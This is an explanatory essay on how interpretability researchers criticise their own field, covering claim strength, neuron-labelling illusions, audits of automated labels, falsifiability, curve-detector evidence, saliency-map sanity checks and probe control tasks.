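# How interpretability researchers criticise their own field: weak evidence, overstated results and proposed reforms

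## What interpretability researchers claim, and what a claim would have to show

Interpretability research explains a machine learning model's behaviour by what happens inside the model or by which inputs it relied on. It is needed because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and the finished network can write text or sort images, but its developers cannot say in detail how. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computation a trained network carries out. Its researchers hope to use that knowledge to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and to predict what a system will do in untested situations.

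Many of the field's sharpest critics work in it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gathers the views of 29 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. It says that people in the field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and that it is often hard to tell a plausible explanation from a faithful one, meaning one that matches what the network computes. How serious this criticism is depends on what researchers claim, because some claims need much more evidence than others.

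### Terms and a running example

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary". In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher score than the wrong one. The model is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

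The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. A neuron's activation is the number it produces on a given input, and a layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces. Each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers has twelve attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, so that something computed at "Mary" can affect the prediction after "to". At the end the model assigns a score to every possible next token.

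A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this token is a name" or "this name has occurred before". Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, and take the property to be more strongly present the further the activations extend in that direction.

Most neurons do not represent a single feature. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, perhaps both first names and chemical formulas. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have neurons by having features share neurons, which works as long as each feature is rarely active. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to separate these features by rewriting the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope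 to find, for example, one direction that represents "repeated name" and nothing else. SAEs became the most popular method of their kind, but simpler methods later beat them at some tasks.

Other tools start from a question the researcher already has. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for the output. For the example sentence, it might shade "Mary" and the second "John". A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, such as whether the person receiving the drink was the first or second name in the sentence.

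Activation patching goes further by intervening in the network. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and sees how the output changes. A related technique, called ablation or knockout, replaces a component's output with zero or with its average. Researchers often use these methods to identify a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they say carries out the task.

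### Four kinds of claim

The study of GPT-2 small is a useful example because it makes claims of four different strengths about the same few attention heads and reports the results that went against those claims.

The most modest claim about part of a network is that it correlates with a concept. Wang and colleagues found three heads in the late layers, which they called Name Mover Heads. At the end of the sentence, these heads directed on average 59% of their attention to the correct name. The more attention such a head gave a name, the more its output pointed towards that name (a correlation above 0.81 on 500 examples). A successful probe provides the same level of evidence. It shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it to produce its answer.

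Researchers have to intervene on the heads to show that they cause the answer. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a matching sentence that contained three unrelated names. For the Name Mover Heads, this sharply reduced the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John". But when they knocked out all three heads at once, they were surprised to find that the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little made up for the loss. The Name Mover Heads therefore contribute to the answer in the intact model, but the model can produce it without them. Whether "these heads produce the answer" is true depends on which intervention is meant.

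A claim about the algorithm needs more evidence still. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains, and they assigned these steps to a circuit of 26 heads. To test this, they knocked out all the other heads. The average score gap was 3.56 in the full model, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the full performance. They called the difference between the two scores faithfulness. This is narrower than faithfulness in the general sense, because it compares only final scores and doesn't test whether the steps in between are right.

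Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that contains two identical sub-circuits and gives the right answer if either of them works. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness despite missing half the mechanism. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks that both get worse by the same amount. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a whole class of heads together, but a deliberate search for damaging combinations found some for which circuit and model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole of the original gap. A smaller circuit, without the heads that act as backups, was about as faithful as the full circuit, so the 87% faithfulness score could not distinguish them. This problem is called a lack of identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations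 equally well instead of singling out one.

Finally, a researcher may claim that the knowledge is useful. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of cases in which the model favoured the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the rise. This was a good, risky prediction, but they conceded that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit, given enough effort. A claim of usefulness therefore needs a baseline, a simpler method that the new one has to beat. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that fair comparisons of this kind on real tasks were still uncommon.

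Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The ladder has three levels, and evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. Observation supports claims about association. Intervention supports claims about what happens, on average over a set of prompts, when one changes something. Claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt are counterfactual and need still stronger evidence.

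Their worked example is refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. If researchers can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening at that layer has an effect under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will still work when people try new ways of getting around the model's safeguards.

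Joshi and colleagues find claims that go beyond the evidence throughout the literature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs activations well provides one workable dictionary, but researchers describe it as having found the network's own concepts. A verbal label that predicts when a feature is active doesn't show what the feature does. When an ablation damages a behaviour, researchers report that they have located the behaviour, though they have only shown an effect of that ablation.

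Some researchers answer that this is more rigour than the work needs. Their approach, called pragmatic interpretability, is to improve methods against measurable goals and worry less about whether an explanation is the only correct one. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy does not show where a method will stop working. They cite probes that read a concept accurately from a model's activations, even though pushing the activations along the same direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour. The pragmatic approach seems sound for claims that a method is useful, because a fair test on the task is the evidence those claims need, but it does not support claims about the algorithm a model uses.

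### Explaining without an answer key

Claims about mechanisms are harder to check than most results in machine learning because there is usually no known right answer to compare an explanation with. Researchers can score an image classifier against labelled pictures, but nobody has labels for what an attention head in GPT-2 small does.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) took a processor whose workings were already known and studied it as a neuroscientist would study a brain. They chose the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and the Atari video game console. Another team had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors and record or disable any of them. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

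First they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and disabling any one of 186 others stopped exactly one. These 186 are parts of simple units such as adders, which one game happened to need at that stage and the others did not. None is specific to a game, although the ordinary logic of a lesion study would imply that some are specific to Donkey Kong.

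The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched at a rate that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct connection with brightness. They also used a statistical technique to infer how regions of the chip influence each other, and it got some links right and others wrong. When they compressed the activity of the whole chip into six components, several matched real signals, including the chip's clock, but this hardly helped to explain how the processor works. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure but fell well short of the understanding that an electrical engineering student has.

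The parallel with interpretability is close. Disabling a transistor is an ablation, and plotting its activity against brightness resembles testing which inputs excite a neuron. The analysis failed even with complete access, which is the advantage that interpretability researchers most often claim over neuroscientists.

Jonas and Kording cautioned that a brain is not a processor, and they thought their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting up a game. The second caveat favours work like that of Wang and colleagues, who picked one narrow task and compared sentences that differed only in the names. Still, the Donkey Kong transistor could be recognised as a mistake because the chip's design was known. The same mistake about a trained network could go unnoticed for years. Jonas and Kording recommended that scientists first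 try their methods on well-understood artificial systems.

### Explanations for what, and for whom?

Even a correct explanation may be useless if nobody has settled its purpose. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the word. He suggested that either everyone agreed on a definition that no one had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature supported the second possibility.

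Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives some information about a finished model without necessarily revealing how it works. Transparency can mean that a person could step through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. Linear models are therefore not always more interpretable than deep networks, contrary to popular belief. Their training is easier to understand, but a linear model with thousands of elaborately constructed inputs may be harder for a person to follow than a compact neural network.

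He was wary of post-hoc explanations. He noted that a saliency map describes the model's behaviour only near one input, and that changing a single pixel can produce a very different map. He also warned that someone who adjusts explanations until users like them may unintentionally produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. He wanted papers to specify a definition and an objective, then show that the explanation meets that objective.

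In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) considered what evidence a claim of interpretability needs. They thought evaluation at the time largely rested on "you'll know it when you see it", and they described three levels of more rigorous evaluation. The most demanding tests the explanation in its real setting, for instance with doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding level gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. The least demanding uses no people and measures a stand-in such as sparsity, which makes sense only if earlier experiments have tied the stand-in to something people need.

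Their rule was that the evaluation should match the claim. The 87% figure for the name-completion circuit comes from a measurement that didn't involve people. Under this rule, it can support a claim about how much of the model's performance the circuit reproduces, but not a claim that someone with the circuit diagram could predict the model's mistakes.

Nearly a decade later, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) supported the same complaint with data. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, they argue that explainable AI built its methods before it set its objectives. They analysed 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve, and 11% included a study with users. But 56% claimed to test faithfulness, so evaluation was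 not entirely absent. The researchers used a language model to read the papers, and it agreed with them in 88% of 25 spot checks. This supports the broad pattern, but 25 checks are too few to confirm the exact percentages.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. About 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and nearly a quarter had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. Yet three quarters said the methods had helped them at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that people in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

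Moshkovitz and colleagues answer the obvious objection that deep learning also ran ahead of its theory and did very well, arguing that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in its measurably better predictions and that explanation methods have none. Their answer is persuasive for methods that promise to help doctors or auditors. They say explicitly that their criticism is aimed less at research on model internals that mainly seeks scientific understanding, although mechanistic interpretability made up 19% of the papers they counted. But mechanistic researchers have also set themselves a practical test. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal, so a circuit diagram that does neither would fail by that definition too.

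## Explanations accepted because they look right

Interpretability researchers often say that part of a network responds to a concept people can recognise, for example that one neuron detects curves and another detects questions about songs. The part, called a unit, may be a neuron, a direction in the space of activations or an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and the concept is its label. A label is a claim about correlation, the most modest kind of claim in the study of GPT-2 small. Researchers have often accepted labels on evidence that could hardly have counted against them, even though labels look easy to check.

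### How a unit gets its label

To label a unit, a researcher runs the network on a large collection of texts or images and ranks them by how strongly the unit responds. The researcher then examines the top ten or twenty, looks for something they share, and writes that down as the label. Papers usually show a handful of these inputs. For image networks, researchers can also use feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts the pixels of an image step by step until the unit responds as strongly as possible.

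Language models can now write the labels. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how a second model, called the explainer, receives passages of text with the unit's activation on each token and writes a short description of what activates the unit.

Labelling a unit from the inputs that activate it most is a quick way to get a hypothesis, and the hypothesis is often right. But those inputs are a tiny and unusual sample. They leave out inputs that activate the unit moderately, inputs that fit the label but don't activate the unit, and everything outside the dataset. They also don't show whether the rest of the network uses the unit.

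Suppose one unit in a language model responds to any noun that follows the word "heavy", and most strongly when that noun is "rain". A researcher runs the model on 100,000 passages, and the unit fires on 1,000 of them. The twenty passages with the strongest activations all mention heavy rain, so the researcher labels the unit "rain". But the unit also fires on "heavy traffic" and "heavy losses", and it does not fire on "a light rain" or "the rain stopped".

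| | Unit fires | Unit is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Passage mentions rain | 200 | 300 |
| Passage does not mention rain | 800 | 98,700 |

The problem shows up in two standard measures, precision and recall. A label's precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, here 200 out of 500, or 40%. Its recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that fit the label, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Yet the label fits all twenty examples the researcher looked at. Twenty passages drawn at random from the 1,000 would have included about four that mention rain, and all twenty would have contained the word "heavy".

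### One neuron, several meanings

Researchers at Google found a real case of this while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model the company released in 2018. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes neuron 221 in the model's last layer. When the researchers ran BERT on questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated this neuron most were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Those results alone would suggest that the neuron responds to questions about song meanings. But the top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and were about historical events, and those from online novels were about characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

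To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four collections: the Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and the novels. They picked neurons at random and, for each one, found the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most. They did the same for random directions in the space of activations, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. For further comparison, they also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them.

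Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons, 82% of the 33 random directions and 14% of the 29 random sets of sentences. So the top sentences mostly did have something in common. But neurons showed patterns no more often than random directions did, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. A clear pattern among the top ten sentences was therefore poor evidence that the neuron stood for that concept.

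Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. First, each collection of sentences has its own quirks, and BERT represents the collections in separate regions of its activation space, so the most extreme sentence in a direction comes from a different region for each collection. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together within a region, so the top ten are often neighbours that resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the direction. Third, people are good at seeing patterns. One annotator found a pattern in 56% of the directions, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions.

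The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others, even though these outliers had accounted for 48% of all top activations.

Some directions in BERT do carry a stable meaning, but most that seemed meaningful did so only within one collection of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily across a neuron's whole range of activation, which avoids relying on the extremes. They found a steady trend for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four at once, which is still far more than chance would produce. The main experiment covered only the last layer of one model and a small number of neurons, so the exact rates may not carry over to other networks. The recommendation to test a label on several collections of text does not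 depend on those rates.

The problem also affects newer tools. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used chat-formatted text to find a sparse-autoencoder feature for refusing harmful requests. The feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text in the same model.

### Testing labels written by a machine

Automated labelling let researchers produce labels far faster than anyone could check them by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of some sample text, then correlating these predictions with the real activations. Most labels scored poorly, but more than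 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that they accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour on the inputs that activated it most strongly.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these high-scoring labels. They treated each label as a prediction that the neuron fires on everything the label describes and on nothing else. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list twenty words or phrases that fit the label, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired. To look for false negatives, they searched a large body of text for strings that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid and threw out the rest.

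The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. On average, a neuron failed to fire on about a third of the inputs that its label described, and the label missed half of the inputs on which the neuron fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence containing "Wednesday" and on a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday". The labels' F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, still averaged 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons scored 0.

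More worrying for anyone who wants to use the scores, GPT-4's own score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1 among these 300 labels. A label with a higher score was no more likely to be accurate. (All 300 had scores above 0.8, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation, so the score may still separate good labels from terrible ones.)

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. GPT-4's score was based on ten passages, five that activated the neuron most and five drawn at random. A neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the label "year 2000 and 2001". Only a passage containing "2001" can expose the mistake. If a fraction *p* of all passages contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p* when *p* is small. Since any given year is rare in a large body of text, the label will usually get a perfect score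 even though it is wrong about half of what it describes.

The same arithmetic applies to the invented "rain" unit. Only 1,100 of the 100,000 passages contradict its label, so a draw of five has about a 5% chance of including one. The other 95% of the time, all ten passages used for the score would fit the label. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using the label itself to sample test cases, so about half the tests in the example would contain "2001".

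They then used activation patching to test whether the neurons had the effects their labels suggested. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If a neuron labelled "years" carries the year, patching in its activation from a prompt about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such tests on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. They chose neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's score for the relevant label, at random, and by a simple measure of how closely a neuron's activity followed the relevant words.

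Neurons chosen by their labels had about the same effect as random ones on most tasks. Only labels about numbers did better than chance, and they did far worse than the simple correlation measure. That measure picked out neurons with large effects, so the test could be passed. But these effects came from hundreds of neurons at a time, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in the expected way. The labels could be wrong, or single neurons could be the wrong thing to label, and the experiment does not fully separate these explanations.

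The audit favours the critics in one respect, because it counts a neuron as firing whenever its activation is above zero, however faint the response. A label might therefore describe a neuron's strong responses well and still do badly in the audit. OpenAI had also acknowledged that the labels were imperfect, since they describe a correlation, could fail on unfamiliar text and leave out a neuron's effects. For example, a label saying that a neuron fires on full stops would not show whether the neuron was preparing a capital letter or counting sentences. The greater danger was in how later users might use a public list of labels and scores.

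Some labels were too vague to test. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", as in "pizza and related food items". Another read "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which makes it unclear whether the neuron should fire on 1995. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, may be better than English for writing explanations.

Bills and colleagues had already raised their scores by having GPT-4 think up possible counterexamples and revise the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Later work turned from neurons to the features that sparse autoencoders extract. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) offers guidelines for writing labels that hold across more of the contexts in which a feature is active, and discusses pitfalls in the existing scores. Wider sampling mainly improves recall,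 because it shows the labeller moderate activations, which a list of only the strongest ones leaves out.

### What a hypothesis has to risk

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition and too rarely makes claims that an experiment could prove wrong. They think researchers assume, without checking, that a method reveals something that matters to how the network works and that the examples they show are typical.

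Pictures make both assumptions easier to miss, because a striking image makes people feel they understand, whether or not the image is accurate. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár. Suppose a neuron responds to visual noise, like the static on an old television. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that actually activate the neuron most. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

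As an example of what they want, they take a hypothesis about neurons that respond selectively to a feature and improve it in steps. Their "very weak" version is that such neurons are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody could refute this, because nobody has said what it would mean for them not to be the foundation.

The "weak" version predicts that if selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. This could turn out false, but it is a weak test because selective neurons might exist by chance or without being important. An "average" hypothesis predicts the result of an intervention. If the network needs selective neurons to reach its best accuracy, then ablating them should lower its accuracy on new data.

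The "strong" version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves should hurt accuracy on images with round objects, and that the loss should be greater for more selective neurons. It also includes a rival hypothesis, so the experiment can favour one account over the other. If the network spreads its information about curves over many neurons, then removing a direction that combines them should do more damage than removing single neurons.

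Most labels stay at the weak stage because they rest on a few well-chosen examples, which show only that a unit with such examples exists. Leavitt and Morcos cite GAN dissection, a study of image generators, as stronger work. In that study, researchers found groups of units that they could manipulate to control whether windows or people appeared in the generated picture.

They also cite cases where an appealing label failed this kind of test. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative, and the "sentiment neuron" became well known. Another team later removed it, and the network could detect sentiment almost as well as before. For image classifiers, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty against neurons that respond selectively to one class of image. The networks largely did without such neurons, and some performed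 better. However, one study of language models found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing others. Removing a neuron from a trained network also cannot show whether the network needed to develop such neurons in the first place, because it has already learned to rely on the one removed.

Some critics who approach interpretability as engineers go further and call evaluation by intuition the field's central fault. They argue that it mistakes a hypothesis for a conclusion, an error Sharkey and colleagues also described, and that it gives researchers bad incentives. If an explanation counts as good when it satisfies the researcher, researchers will favour methods that explain simple mechanisms, because those are easy to grasp. Showing selected examples in papers also encourages methods with impressive best cases, but someone checking a model for dangerous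 behaviour needs to know how a method performs on average or at its worst. Quantifying the results is not enough either, because researchers often design a new test for each paper and can pick one that suits their method.

These critics want researchers to show that explanations help with useful tasks, such as finding a flaw that someone has deliberately hidden in a network. This is a stronger demand than falsifiability. In the invented example, the label "noun after 'heavy'" is correct and an experiment could have refuted it, even if no engineer ever has a use for it.

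Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they rate four families of methods on each standard. None meets all three. Probes come closest, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and a "no" for reproducibility. Reading explanations off a model's attention fails all three. Concept bottleneck models, which base their output on concepts chosen in advance, meet the falsifiability standard but fail on prediction. This is a position paper, so the ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than a count of studies.

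They think the field has made progress, because causal and mechanistic work more often states weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses, while much earlier work was only descriptive. But they find that intervening on many proposed features affects several behaviours at once, that the same intervention works on one input and fails on a similar one, and that several different features can appear to control the same behaviour.

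One of their examples, on translation, shows why a label's exact wording can matter. English does not mark the doctor's gender in "The doctor lost a stethoscope", but a Spanish translation must choose one. Suppose a neuron makes the model choose the masculine form, and every doctor in the researcher's data is a man. The labels "doctor" and "male" then fit equally well. If "doctor" is correct, the neuron reveals a bias about professions, but if "male" is correct, it simply expresses the person's gender. More examples of male doctors cannot show which label is correct, so the researcher has to find text that only one of them fits.

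### When several kinds of evidence agree

Careful looking can still be worthwhile, and the best example is a study of ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) wrote *Curve Detectors* to persuade sceptics that at least these neurons respond to a meaningful feature, with each detecting curves at a particular angle. They split the claim into parts that could fail separately. The neurons had to fire because of curves themselves, not something that tends to accompany curves. They had to respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and have no important second function. Together, they had to cover every orientation.

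Cammarata and colleagues began by applying feature visualisation to a neuron, which produced curves every time, even when they rewarded the program for making its images different from one another. They then looked at images from the neuron's whole range of activation. The neuron responded most strongly to clear curves, more weakly to curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and most negatively to curves facing the other way. Many of the top images were clocks, so a researcher who saw only those might have called it a clock detector. To rule out that explanation, they traced which signals from the previous layer had excited the neuron, and found that the curves in the images were responsible.

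Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them, and its activation differed clearly between his categories. When the team rotated images, each neuron stopped firing as the next one started. Finally, they drew artificial curves, some of which produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average. Sharp angles produced weaker activations, which increased as the team rounded the angles into curves.

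The case is strong because these methods would go wrong in different ways. The BERT illusion arose because each collection of text had its own peculiarities, but an artificial curve on a plain background does not come from any collection. In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), members of the same team worked out from the network's weights how it computes curves, then set the weights of a new network by hand. The new network's neurons responded to artificial curves in roughly the same way as the originals. That would be hard to achieve with a badly mistaken idea of what the neurons compute.

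Even so, the study is weak on the same point that Huang and colleagues challenged. Most of the images that Cammarata had classed as curves fell in the range where the neuron fired weakly or not at all, partly because strong activations are so rare. The team did not publish a precision-recall curve, arguing that labelling errors would dominate the recall figure. They weighted each image by its contribution to the neuron's average output, and by that measure curves and imperfect curves made up 55%.

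Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noise. Cammarata had stared at hundreds of curves and was seeing after-images, and the team later found faint curves in many of the images he had classed as unrelated. Their explanation is plausible, but correcting the human labels with a picture of what excited the neuron is somewhat circular, and a second labeller would have helped.

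Their evidence is mostly about what makes the neurons fire. Leavitt and Morcos would also ask whether the classifier gets worse at recognising round objects without those neurons.

The work took months, although the team had expected to need a week. They maintain that such effort is usually unnecessary, because a feature visualisation and some dataset examples are together strong evidence, and they say they had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance. Further tests confirmed that first impression, but one case cannot establish how often first impressions are right, and the BERT experiment gives a reason to expect many failures. Their own article describes a milder failure, in which a neuron in the next layer looked like a curve detector with some confusing extra responses until dataset examples showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

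Chris Olah, who co-wrote the curve study, later defended qualitative research more generally in an essay with Adam Jermyn. The study's ten neurons did not cover all orientations evenly, and the team thought that neurons responding to two orientations at once helped fill the gaps. Polysemantic neurons had been a serious obstacle to the original project. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search the same network for curve features that inspecting single neurons could not find.

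## Missing controls: methods that also find structure in random networks

In the BERT experiment, annotators found patterns about as often in the top sentences for random directions as in those for neurons. The random directions served as a null model, a case with nothing to find, used to check whether a method appears to find something anyway. The most common null model in interpretability is an untrained network with the same architecture as the real one but random weights. Researchers can also train a network on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a dog may be labelled "teapot". Such a network can memorise its training pictures, but learning what dogs look like would not help it predict the labels.

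If a convincing result is just as likely on a random network as on a trained one, it is not evidence of what the trained network learned. It may still be evidence about something else, such as the text or images the researcher fed in.

### Saliency maps that ignore the network

A saliency map is supposed to show which pixels an image classifier relied on, so destroying what the classifier has learned ought to change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and illustrated it with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The simplest explanation of this function's output is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), which gives the effect of a small change in each input, so changing the weights changes the explanation. A method that gave the same explanation whatever the weights were could not be explaining the function.

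For real networks, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, either in stages until the whole network was random or in one layer at a time with the others left unchanged, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. They measured similarity in several ways, including whether the two maps ranked the pixels in the same order.

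*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produce explanations that are largely independent of both the model's weights and its training data, though both methods had done well on other measures of quality. Such explanations can still look convincing. An edge detector outlines the objects in any photograph without having learned to recognise them, and someone who sees a neat outline of a bird may conclude that the classifier relied on the bird.

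The main objection is that the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. It trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and left a third random. A good map should highlight the object that the network had to name. Guided backpropagation and ordinary backpropagation both passed this test, and their maps looked different from those of the random network. The original test therefore shows that a plausible map from guided backpropagation is weak evidence on ordinary photographs, which are what most users have, but not that the method always ignores the network.

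Passing the randomisation test shows that a method's maps depend on the model's weights, but the maps can still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers sometimes claim more than this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the layers of its image classifier changed the maps a lot, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions really are what the model sees.

### What a probe learns by itself

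Probes have a different problem, because a probe is itself a trained model. If it predicts from BERT's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb, BERT may have worked this out, or the probe may have memorised which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the probe's share. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. These tags mean nothing, so BERT cannot have learned them, and a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. They then defined

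selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes both label 97% of words with the correct part of speech, but one also gets 92% of the random tags right while the other gets 70%. Their selectivities, the differences between these two accuracies, are 5 and 27 percentage points. The second probe's accuracy on parts of speech is better evidence about the network, because that probe is worse at memorising arbitrary tags.

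Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks did, and were more selective. The neural probes were more accurate on a harder task, finding which words in a sentence depend on which others. Hewitt and Liang could make the neural probes more selective with little loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, often failed to do this. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

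Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) accepted the need for a control but disputed this one in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. A probe might do this badly and still learn something that resembles grammar well, so a large gap between its scores on the grammar and control tasks does not prove that the grammar came from the network.

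The measure can also mislead in the other direction, by making a selective probe look unselective. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that the paper's other experiments had shown to be the most selective of those compared. On this measure it looked the least selective, because it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. The researchers concluded that it was wrong to assume activations cannot help with random tags. Activations do help, because they identify the word, and the word determines its tag.

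Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule needs more bits, so memorisation worsens its score even when its accuracy is high. They reported that this made tuning probes for selectivity unnecessary.

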